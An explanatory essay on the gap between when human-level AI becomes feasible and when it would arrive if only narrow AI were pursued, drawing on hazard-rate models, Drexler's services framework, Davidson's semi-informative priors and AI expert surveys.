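# How long human-level AI could lag behind its feasibility if it came only through narrow AI

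## What the gap is and why it is hard to measure

Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as people can. Narrow AI is built and improved for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, translating text or driving a car. Human-level AI could become possible in one year and first exist in a later one. Suppose it became technically possible while nobody was trying to build it, and every laboratory kept improving its narrow systems. Human-level AI might still emerge, unplanned, as those systems grew more capable. The questions are how many years that would take and how much sooner a team trying to build it would have succeeded.

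A world in which researchers pursue only narrow AI is less far-fetched than it may sound, because AI research was mostly narrow by choice for a good part of its history. When John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, it meant machines that think, learn and reason the way people do. That proved very hard, and over the following decades, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), the field drifted into "solving just one (type of) problem at a time". In 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined "artificial general intelligence" as a book title to name the original aim.

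### Arriving on purpose and arriving by accident

A deliberate project is an organised effort whose stated aim is human-level AI. OpenAI is the clearest example. As Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), its charter states the goal of artificial general intelligence "that benefits all of humanity".

Accidental arrival means reaching human-level AI by improving narrow systems, without aiming for it. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, one participant doubted that narrow systems lead to general ones, because a self-driving car told to go from California to Japan will not start building a boat. Another replied that if engineers kept improving the car, it might come closer to doing so. One version might check for a ferry, and a later one might find a boat supplier and buy a boat. Each step is a sensible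 product feature, so engineers could add it without trying to build a general mind.

Human-level AI could also arrive by accident across many programs rather than inside one. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, K. Eric Drexler described AI as a growing stock of services that each perform some task. Since those tasks include AI research, the services could eventually cover nearly everything, including the development of new services. In that case, nobody may notice when AI reaches human level.

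### The parts of feasibility

The feasibility date is the earliest date at which a competent, funded team that tried could have built human-level AI. This requires more than physical possibility. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) illustrates the difference with the example of Niagara Falls. The exact arrangement of its water over the last ten minutes is possible, since it just occurred, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose.

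Building an AI system requires enough hardware, a known method, enough data and an affordable price, and these conditions are met in different years. Alexander Wissner-Gross collected the dates of the methods and data for six well-publicised AI advances in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge.

| Advance | Year achieved | Core method published | Key data available |
|---|---|---|---|
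| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 1984 | 1991 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 1983 | 1991 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 1988 | 2005 |
| Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 1991 | 2010 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | 2014 | 1989 | 2010 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games | 2015 | 1992 | 2013 |

Across six famous AI successes, the method was on average about eighteen years old when the advance came, and the data less than three, so the gap looks much longer if feasibility is dated by the method than by the data. Wissner-Gross concluded that data may have been the limiting factor. That may be right, but the six successes are a small, hand-picked sample, the list omits hardware, and five of the six winning systems (all but Deep Blue) used a *variant* of the old method, which was presumably newer.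 Cause and effect are also unclear. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the breakthrough, so its team seems more likely to have collected the data when it needed it than to have been held up by the lack of it.

Hardware gives another date, and a blurry one. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates when a machine could do as many computations per second as a human brain at the cost of a human worker, which it puts at about $2.6 million of equipment lasting three years. The calculation is

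T = log_R (H / C)

where T is the number of years to wait, H is the computing speed per dollar that the standard requires, C is the speed a dollar bought in 2017, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. H came out at 4 to 130 billion operations per second per dollar, and C at 0.3 to 30 billion. With growth of 16% a year, the slow end of the range, T runs from minus 14 to plus 41. In other words the hardware date lay somewhere between 2003 and 2058. After weighing wider and narrower versions of the inputs, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that the date had already passed.

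Others think far less hardware would be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, if somebody knew the method and had spent a few years refining it. This estimate covers only running the system, and training it would probably take much more computation.

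The proviso about the method matters because a better method needs less hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) needed for a fixed level of ability has been falling. The median estimate is about tenfold a year, but individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this way of measuring "quite unreliable". If the true rate is anywhere near tenfold, a method that is a few years newer cuts the hardware requirement by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so we can't say when hardware became good enough without specifying the method.

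AI methods did not always depend on the newest machines. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two recent language models and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. Hardware would therefore have allowed many of these ideas to come earlier, though it is unclear whether anyone would have recognised their value on small machines.

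The date when human-level AI becomes feasible depends on how much money people are prepared to spend, which depends partly on whether they want human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. With better algorithms included, it estimates that the effective compute available grows about tenfold a year, which implies that algorithms contribute a factor of roughly 2.7. If human-level AI needed a thousand times more effective compute than anyone can currently afford, cheaper hardware alone would provide it in about 17 years. Adding better algorithms would shorten that to 5 years on a constant budget, or 3 if budgets kept growing too.

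Researchers use the forecasting term "overhang" in several incompatible senses, as *Taboo “compute overhang”* complains, and none of them quite means the gap between feasibility and arrival. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which plenty of hardware already exists by the time somebody writes the software. The alternative is that the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive.

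### Feasible as judged then, or as judged now

Suppose a firm builds a program in 2030 that translates sign language. Its engineers then run the same method on a computer from 2018, using videos that were already online that year, and it works. By *hindsight feasibility*, the program became feasible in 2018, because the hardware and data were sufficient even though nobody knew the method. But the method relies on a trick that a university group first published in 2027. *Contemporary feasibility* counts only the knowledge, tools and money available at the time, so by that measure the program became feasible around 2027. A rich enough team might have found the trick in 2023, but nobody can check that. The program was therefore twelve years late by the first measure and about three years late by the second.

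Contemporary feasibility is the relevant kind when deciding whether to start a deliberate project, because the project has to work with what people know at the time. Much of the historical evidence is about hindsight feasibility, which is far easier to establish.

### Two subtractions

The gap is the arrival date minus the feasibility date. The extra delay is how much later accidental arrival comes than arrival through a deliberate project, counting both from the same feasibility date. With made-up numbers:

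1. **Year 0:** human-level AI becomes feasible.
2. **Year 2:** a deliberate project that started in year 0 succeeds. Its gap is 2 − 0 = 2 years.
3. **Year 9:** people working only on narrow AI reach human-level AI by accident. Their gap is 9 − 0 = 9 years.

If human-level AI would arrive 9 years after it became feasible through narrow AI alone, but 2 years after through a project that set out to build it, the extra delay is 9 − 2 = 7 years. The deliberate project has a gap too, because hiring, failed attempts and training all take time.

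The extra delay might be short, or even zero. In a short exchange on an internet forum, *AI origin question*, one person listed products that might become generally intelligent unplanned, among them a better Siri, a program that writes advertisements and a program that trades shares. Another answered that if people know enough about AI to make such a thing general "by mistake", they know enough to build a general one intentionally. This is a good reason to think that a deliberate project would not come later than the accident, but a weaker reason to think that it would come much sooner. The first person raised this problem by asking how people got that knowledge, and whether nobody used it to make money before they could tell that it was sufficient. If the decisive knowledge comes out of the narrow work itself, in its last year, then a deliberate project has very little to exploit before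 that year, and the extra delay is short.

### Why nobody can observe the gap

Before human-level AI exists, nobody knows whether the feasibility date has passed. A failed attempt provides little evidence either way, because the cause could have been weak hardware, a missing method, or a bad team. After human-level AI exists, engineers can try the method that worked on older machines, but this shows only whether those machines could have run it (hindsight feasibility), not whether a team could have built it at the time.

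The extra delay is even harder to measure, because years 2 and 9 in the timeline belong to different histories. If the deliberate project succeeds in year 2, the accident of year 9 never happens. There is only one history of AI, so we have no control group to compare it with. That history is also poorly suited to measuring accidents, because companies are trying to build AGI deliberately. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the creation of AGI as "now the explicit goal of leading AI companies". Those companies' spending has advanced the hardware, and many narrow products now run on their models. Without these companies, the feasibility date would probably be different, so counting both arrivals from the same year 0 is a simplification.

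"Accidental" is also a matter of degree. If most people on a translation team want better translations, two privately hope to build a general mind, and the manager mentions AGI when asking for money, it is unclear what the team is aiming at. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the ability to plan and an awareness of the wider world could appear in AI systems whose builders were not aiming for them. It gives more weight, though, to the possibility that people will want these abilities because they are useful. An engineer who adds planning to a delivery robot because customers will pay for it has deliberately built one ingredient of human-level AI without intending to build the whole. Accidents also happen inside deliberate projects. Large language models, for example, have shown abilities that their developers did not intend.

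Even the date when human-level AI arrives is hard to establish. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

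Definitions of human-level AI disagree about what has to arrive. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of that year, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. AI Impacts, by contrast, lets a *set* of systems count, as long as together they reach human level on virtually all tasks. A large enough collection of narrow products could meet that definition without any one of them passing the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. If human-level AI came only as a by-product of narrow AI, the choice of definition could therefore change its arrival date by years.

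### What depends on the length

If every company and government decided in year 0 of the timeline not to build human-level AI, but continued working on narrow AI, they would gain seven years, perhaps for safety research or for passing laws. If human-level AI instead arrived by accident in year 3, they would gain only one year.

The length of the gap also determines whether a forecast of when human-level AI becomes feasible can serve as a forecast of when it arrives. If the gap is a few months, a chart of hardware prices can be used to forecast both. If it is nine years, somebody who correctly predicts feasibility in 2035 should expect human-level AI in 2044. AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI will very likely be feasible, and that it will very likely be created because it would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market. The second claim depends on somebody having an incentive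 to build it. It gives no date, and it would be much weaker in a world where everyone stuck to narrow AI.

Very little published work directly addresses the length of this gap. AI Impacts (2020) listed the questions about advanced AI that it considered particularly important, including when human-level AI will come and by what methods, but not how far its arrival lags behind feasibility. The researcher Katja Grace came closest to a direct answer in 2014, when she judged in passing that narrow work would reach human-level AI anyway and "not take that much longer". No careful numerical estimate seems to exist.

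The remaining evidence is indirect. Waiting-time models, such as one from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assign a chance of success to each year of work and calculate the likely wait. Surveys record when AI researchers expect machines to be able to do human work, and how much they think effort matters. The history of invention includes things that people could have made long before anyone did. Studies of research policy compare programmes that pursue a set target with research that has none. Programmers have applied new methods to old AI problems to see how early people could have solved them. Language models grew out of work on particular language tasks into systems with very wide abilities, partly at companies that wanted such systems. Anyone who proposes to ban general AI while allowing narrow AI is assuming, explicitly or not, that the gap has some particular length.

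## Models of how long an unplanned arrival would take

If a machine is possible and extremely valuable, somebody will probably build it eventually. AI Impacts lays out this argument in ten steps for superhuman AI, meaning AI that reaches human level and is clearly better than people at some tasks.

The first seven steps are about feasibility. Human-level intelligence is physically possible because human brains exist, although the proof is all the brains together, since no single brain can do every job. Brains do not seem to be near the limit of intelligence, since people can play perfect tic-tac-toe but not perfect Go. Machines have built-in advantages, such as chips that run about ten million times faster than neurons fire. AI already does many human-like things, such as recognising images and writing, so it would be surprising if doing them at a human level took completely different methods.

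The last three steps are about motive. The makers of an AI worth as much as the world's labour market could probably keep a good part of that value, as makers of commercial software do, so somebody is likely to make it. AI Impacts considers the step from value to motive relatively uncertain, because social or legal penalties could cancel out the profit.

The ten steps lead to the conclusion that superhuman AI will very likely exist "at some point", but they don't narrow down when. If somebody has a 50% chance of building it in each year after it becomes feasible, it will almost certainly exist eventually. The same is true at a chance of one in a thousand per year, but the median wait is then about 700 years.

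The financial motive in the argument also fits a deliberate project better than an unplanned arrival. The value of the world's labour goes to whoever delivers human-level AI. A firm that works only on narrow AI is paid for the next small improvement to its translator or its car, and it isn't obvious that a series of such payments leads to human-level AI.

### The 2014 exchange

Katja Grace and several others debated this in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. Grace began with a remark by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson that cautious researchers had shifted their focus from "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence, to "weak AI", which helps people think. In response, she judged that work on weak AI would produce strong AI "regardless", and not much later than if people were explicitly trying to build it.

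One participant objected that people had once expected chess programs to lead to general AI. Those programs produced efficient ways to search through huge numbers of moves, but almost nothing resembling the way people group information into meaningful chunks. The researcher Richard Ngo later made a broader version of this point in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, observing that AI had met several "grand challenges" with systems far less general than people had thought necessary. This counts against Grace's view, because if a task that seems to require general intelligence turns out to have a narrow solution, a firm that only wants the task done will use it.

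Grace answered that there was probably no sharp line between weak and strong AI, so people who kept making weak AI more useful would end up with strong AI. Her example was a self-driving car that ends up buying a boat. If the boat supplier were also automated and in close communication with the car, she argued, the result would not be very different from a car that could make a boat. But she thought it unlikely that a car would ever need to build a boat, which weakens the example. Current self-driving cars only drive, and product improvement won't lead them to build boats if no customer wants that feature.

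Another participant described an "AGI winter", in which funders, disappointed by general AI projects, move their money to less risky narrow work. Narrow systems then become superhuman in their own fields, but nobody combines them. The participant compared this to water heated past its boiling point, which stays liquid until a grain of salt makes it explode into steam. The grain of salt could be a small project unable to make its system safe. In this scenario the gap might be long, and outsiders could not tell when it was about to end.

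Grace doubted that narrow skills would accumulate this way. Having two AIs may be much like having one AI with both of their skills, in which case a large enough collection of narrow systems is already close to a general one. Or people may reliably combine two skills in one system whenever they have both and the combination is useful.

This is convincing only for skills that some AI system already has. For example, joining GPT-5 to ten other systems that also couldn't store new long-term memories would not have given any of them that ability.

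### A waiting-time model

A simple model turns "not much later" into years. The hazard rate, r, is the chance per year that human-level AI arrives, given that it is already feasible and has not arrived yet. If r stays constant, the chance of waiting longer than t years is

S(t) = e^(−rt)

The mean wait is 1/r. The median is ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r, and the actual wait is equally likely to be shorter or longer than this. The mean is higher because a few very long waits raise it.

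The rates in the table are illustrative, not estimates. The deliberate project has a rate of 0.5 a year and narrow AI a rate of 0.1. (These are continuous rates, so 0.5 means a 39% chance of success within the first year, not 50%.)

| Case | Rate per year | Mean wait | Median wait | Nine waits in ten are shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate project | 0.5 | 2 years | 1.4 years | 4.6 years |
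| Narrow AI, constant rate | 0.1 | 10 years | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| Narrow AI, growing rate | 0.1·e^(0.5t) | 3 years | 3 years | 5.1 years |

With constant rates, relying on narrow AI adds 8 years if we compare the means, or 5.5 if we compare the medians. The delay could be much longer, since an accidental arrival has a one in ten chance of taking more than 23 years.

But the rate probably wouldn't stay constant, because narrow systems keep improving and hardware keeps getting cheaper. In the last row of the table, the accidental rate starts at 0.1 and grows by about 65% a year. To find the median, add up the rate over time and see when the total reaches ln 2:

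0.2 · (e^(0.5t) − 1) = ln 2, so t = 2 · ln(1 + 5 · ln 2) ≈ 3 years

The accidental rate reaches the deliberate project's 0.5 after 3.2 years. The deliberate project would presumably benefit from the same progress. If that project's rate grew equally fast, its median wait would fall from 1.4 years to 1.1, and the extra delay would be about 1.9 years instead of 5.5.

Growth also makes the starting rate matter much less. Suppose the accidental rate starts at 0.01 a year instead of 0.1. If it stays constant, the median wait rises from 7 years to 69. If it grows by 65% a year, the median rises only from 3 years to 7. So someone who thinks an accident is very unlikely at first can still expect a short gap if the chance rises quickly.

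### What sets the rate

If several teams work independently, their rates add. Twenty teams with a rate of 0.005 each have a combined rate of 0.1, and forty such teams would halve the expected wait. The rates don't simply add if all the teams lack the same idea, because extra teams then help little until somebody has it. One way to estimate such rates is to look at past cases in which several people independently made the same discovery.

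The rate also depends on how much customers will pay for a little more generality. Two participants in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* thought they would pay little. One pointed out that simple statistical methods are surprisingly hard to beat, and concluded that "Intelligence is usually more trouble than it's worth." The other thought companies wanted superhuman performance quickly and cheaply, and that making an AI more human-like would only add cost and delay. If they are right, a firm with a good narrow product has little reason to broaden it.

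Finally, there may be a step on the way to human-level AI that nobody will pay for. Suppose the route has five steps, and narrow work completes each at a rate of 0.5 a year. The mean wait is then 5 × 2 = 10 years, the same as with a single constant rate of 0.1 a year, although a very early arrival is much less likely. If one of the five steps has no commercial use, and somebody stumbles on it at a rate of only 0.02 a year, the mean wait becomes 4 × 2 + 50 = 58 years. A deliberate project would save the most time in this case, because it would work on the unprofitable step directly.

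### One general system or many services

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that there is little practical reason to build a single general agent. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Customers as a whole need a way to get new services made, but services that do AI research could provide this without a general agent. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. When a new task falls into a gap between the tiles, other services train a system to fill it, which takes extra data and computing the first time.

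Drexler counts a broad, integrated and extensible collection of services as general AI. By that standard, human-level AI arrives when the services cover enough tasks, without a final invention. His account also gives a reason to expect unplanned progress toward it to speed up, because some of the services do AI research and so help develop the rest faster.

If only a single general system counts as human-level AI, Drexler's argument suggests a longer lag, since nobody needs such a system and firms have no reason to hurry. He still thought such systems were likely unless somebody prevented them, because advanced services would make them easier to build and many people want to create AGI. The second reason would not apply if nobody were trying.

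Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services could replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But he expected unified systems to outcompete them eventually, partly because many tasks don't split neatly into parts. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could maintain that impression while another wrote the reply.

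Ngo's other main argument was about cost. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably cheaper to build one system that has them, and cheaper still if that system can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo also expected firms to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's advice or the way another carries it out, the firm has no reason to keep them, and its narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them. This is Grace's A+B, but Ngo gives a reason why a firm that only wanted to save money would build it.

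In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguished lumps in innovation from lumps in tasks. He had long argued that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, so a small AI project is unlikely to leap suddenly ahead of the world. Drexler's argument is about lumps in tasks, or how far useful work comes in bundles that a single system has to handle. Both kinds affect the gap between feasibility and arrival. If innovation comes in small pieces, the chance of an accidental arrival should rise fairly smoothly, but if one large piece is missing, narrow AI could be stuck for decades. If tasks come in large bundles, firms have to build fairly general systems just to sell their products.

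Four years later, Drexler revised part of his view in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but large language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that they would be more complex than a collection of services. He also noted that developers can easily adapt a general model to a particular task. This undercuts the 2014 view that generality is an expensive extra, because a firm that wants a narrow product may find it cheapest to start with a general model. Events have favoured Ngo on this point, although firms with no interest in general AI might not have built the general model in the first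 place.

### Getting a rate from research effort

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to derive a hazard rate from the amount of research people have done. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not exist yet. He then asked what chance this person should give to AGI arriving soon.

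The model treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown but fixed chance of success. An old rule by the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which gives 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the years up to 2036. Unfortunately, the same rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the starting chance of 1/2 with a much smaller one, 1/N. In the simplest version of the model, the chance after n failures is then

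p = 1/(N + n)

To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with other things that people have tried to do or that have changed the world.

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to develop.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, his conservative estimate was a starting chance of 1/300 a year.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.
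- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** These are so rare that the chance for AGI in particular should be below 1/130 a year.

He thought the first comparison was the most relevant and the conjectures the least. His central choice was 1/300, but he considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. By 2020 the chance had fallen to 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, or 0.27% a year, which makes AGI about 4% likely by 2036.

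A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. The hazard rate for a year is then roughly the number of trials in that year multiplied by the chance per trial. Publication figures suggested that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which gives about ten trials a year. American research as a whole was growing by 4.3%, which would give about four. This doubled his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%. When he instead counted increases in the computing power of the largest training run, the estimate rose to 15%. His overall estimate, which mixed these methods and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

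Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. The lack of a clear-cut trial hardly affects the results, because if a trial is a month instead of a year, there are twelve times as many trials, each with a smaller chance. Choosing the probability is a more serious problem, because the answer depends mostly on N, and N depends on which comparisons one finds relevant. Davidson accepts that this choice is highly subjective.

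Davidson acknowledges that his fixed chance of success per trial is also unrealistic. He compared it with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the two kinds of model gave results within a factor of two of each other, because the step-by-step models included no information about how many steps were left in 2020. Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about how close existing systems are to AGI, which many people would now consider the most important evidence.

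Even if Davidson's numbers are right, they estimate when AGI will arrive, not how long it will lag behind its feasibility. He counts from the start of serious research, not from when success became feasible, so his 64 failures may include decades in which nobody could have succeeded. His 0.27% for the year after 2020 combines the chance that AGI was already feasible with the chance that somebody would then build it. He would get the same figure if AGI had a 1% chance of being feasible and researchers had a 27% chance of building it each year if it was, or if AGI was certainly feasible and they had a 0.27% chance each year. The mean gap is about four years in the first case and about 364 in the second.

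Davidson tried starting the clock in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. That is closer to a feasibility date, though only for hardware. With a starting chance of 1/300, the later start raised the estimated chance of human-level AI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The model can't separate accidental arrival from deliberate arrival either. Its most important comparison is with fields whose researchers were explicitly trying to reach a goal, but its count of researcher-years includes everyone in AI, many of whom worked on narrow problems. It counts a year spent on a better translator as much towards AGI as a year spent on AGI itself, so in effect it assumes that the extra delay is zero. Estimating the delay would require knowing how many years of narrow work equal one year of direct work. The illustrative rates of 0.1 and 0.5 amount to a guess of five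 years, if equal numbers of researchers do each kind of work.

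## What surveys of experts say about feasibility and deliberate effort

AI researchers might know from experience how much a year of narrow work contributes to human-level AI compared with a year of direct work, but nobody seems to have asked them. However, many have said in surveys when they expect human-level AI, and a few have said how much the pace would change with more money or less effort.

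### What the dates refer to

AI Impacts and its collaborators have run the largest series of these surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they asked nearly the same questions of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

Part of the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covered 39 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or wiring a new house. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This definition is almost exactly that of contemporary feasibility. It implies that a leading laboratory that starts on the feasibility date succeeds within a year. So for anything dated this way, the gap between feasibility and an accidental arrival differs from the extra delay by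 less than a year.

The wording for human-level AI is looser. "High-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". The milestone therefore doesn't depend on employers using the machines, but it is less clear whether somebody must have built them.

Some other surveys asked directly about arrival. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when such machines would "exist", and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. That is two decades before the feasibility date that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2016. Since a technology can't arrive before it is feasible, the difference must come from the people asked or from the definition. Müller and Bostrom's definition was easier to meet, because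 a machine only had to carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | Researchers taking part | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

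The 2023 answers about tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Both questions are about feasibility, so this difference doesn't measure the gap between feasibility and arrival. The occupations question is the more explicit, since its wording is about when machines "could be built" to do any job. If the tasks question were about arrival, the answers would put the arrival of human-level AI 69 years before its feasibility, which is impossible.

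Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but they suspect the framing. People asked about occupations had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have had physical work in mind, or ignored the instruction about adoption. A post on the forum LessWrong, *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, notes that pooling the two sets of answers gives 2073, but it isn't clear why averaging such different answers would be better than using either one.

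### More money for people who are already trying

One small survey came closer to measuring the effect of deliberate effort. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers interested in general AI. They asked when AI would reach several milestones and how the dates would change if general AI research received $100 billion a year.

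Without the extra money, the median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, 2040 for passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the predictions changed by only a few years with the money. Because of a typing error, some questionnaires gave the sum as $1 billion, so respondents were not all considering the same amount.

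The experts' reasons are more useful than the dates. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), many experts surveyed argued that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money can't buy. Several thought that massive funding would slow the field down, because researchers would turn to administration and making money. Others pointed to well-funded failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had followed a single approach. One said that general AI would be built on tools developed from earlier ones, and that these tools would need time to mature even in a crash programme. Goertzel and colleagues thought this scepticism was probably sincere, since the experts stood to gain most from the money.

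The difference of a few years is a poor estimate of the extra delay, because the survey compared a small deliberate effort with an enormous one. The extra delay depends on the difference between no deliberate effort and some, which could be much larger if the first dedicated team speeds progress more than the next hundred.

Two of the experts' reasons would each explain why extra funding has little effect, but they suggest different delays if human-level AI came only through narrow AI. If a few dedicated people make the breakthroughs, a world without those people might wait a very long time. If progress depends on the slow improvement of tools, the extra delay might be short, because narrow AI work would improve many of the same tools.

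The experts may have been wrong about money. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The work is arguably of Nobel quality and came 19 years before the median date. Companies pursuing general AI had spent heavily by then, but we can't tell from this how much later the result would have come without their money.

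### Less effort, or less of everything

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists questions from its 2016 survey about how various inputs affect AI research, but reports no answers to them. The 2023 survey provides at least a ranking of the inputs. Its respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available.

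The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms the least. They considered all five inputs important, and the differences were fairly small. Unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

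Answers of this kind are easy to convert into years of delay. If halving an input would have reduced a decade's progress by a fraction x, the field would have needed 10/(1 − x) years to make the full decade's progress. If x were one quarter, for illustration, it would have needed 13.3 years, a delay of 3.3 years.

But the question was about removing effort, whereas a world that pursues only narrow AI would redirect it, perhaps with the same number of researchers working on translation software and self-driving cars instead. Still, the ranking is weak evidence that the extra delay could be modest. Narrow AI also creates demand for cheap computing, so the input respondents considered most important would keep improving, though perhaps more slowly.

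### People who aim at human-level AI and people who don't

If deliberate work on general AI matters a great deal, the people doing it might be expected to know. In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts grouped published predictions by who made them and estimated the year by which each person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty. The median was 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everybody else.

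Müller and Bostrom found a smaller difference. Their 72 respondents from general AI conferences gave a median date of 2040, while the 29 who were among the most cited authors in AI gave a median of 2050.

AI Impacts offers two main explanations. The first is that people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to make it their career, so these specialists would be too optimistic even if researchers as a whole were right on average. The second is that the specialists know something others don't. AI Impacts estimated that selection accounts for at most about two decades of the difference between the two groups, and could not rule out that the specialists were better informed. Wishful thinking might also play a part.

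The 18-year gap between the specialists' 2033 and the others' 2051 probably reflects a disagreement about when the same event would come, in a world where some people work on general AI and others don't. It would measure the extra delay from relying on narrow AI only if each group had ignored the other's work, with the specialists predicting when deliberate work would succeed and the others predicting when narrow work would.

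### How far to trust the answers

The samples that bear most directly on deliberate effort are tiny. The AGI-09 survey had 21 respondents, including six PhD students and a patent attorney. They answered on paper and not anonymously, and Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown. Müller and Bostrom's own survey also had a selection problem. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that people from the general AI conferences were the largest group in their sample and the most likely to reply. Of those invited, 65% answered, compared with 29% of the most cited authors.

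The AI Impacts surveys are much larger, but only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. In 2016, 21% did, and they differed only slightly from a sample of those who hadn't replied in seniority, citations, gender and country. That makes a large bias less likely, though the people who didn't reply could still have different opinions about AI progress.

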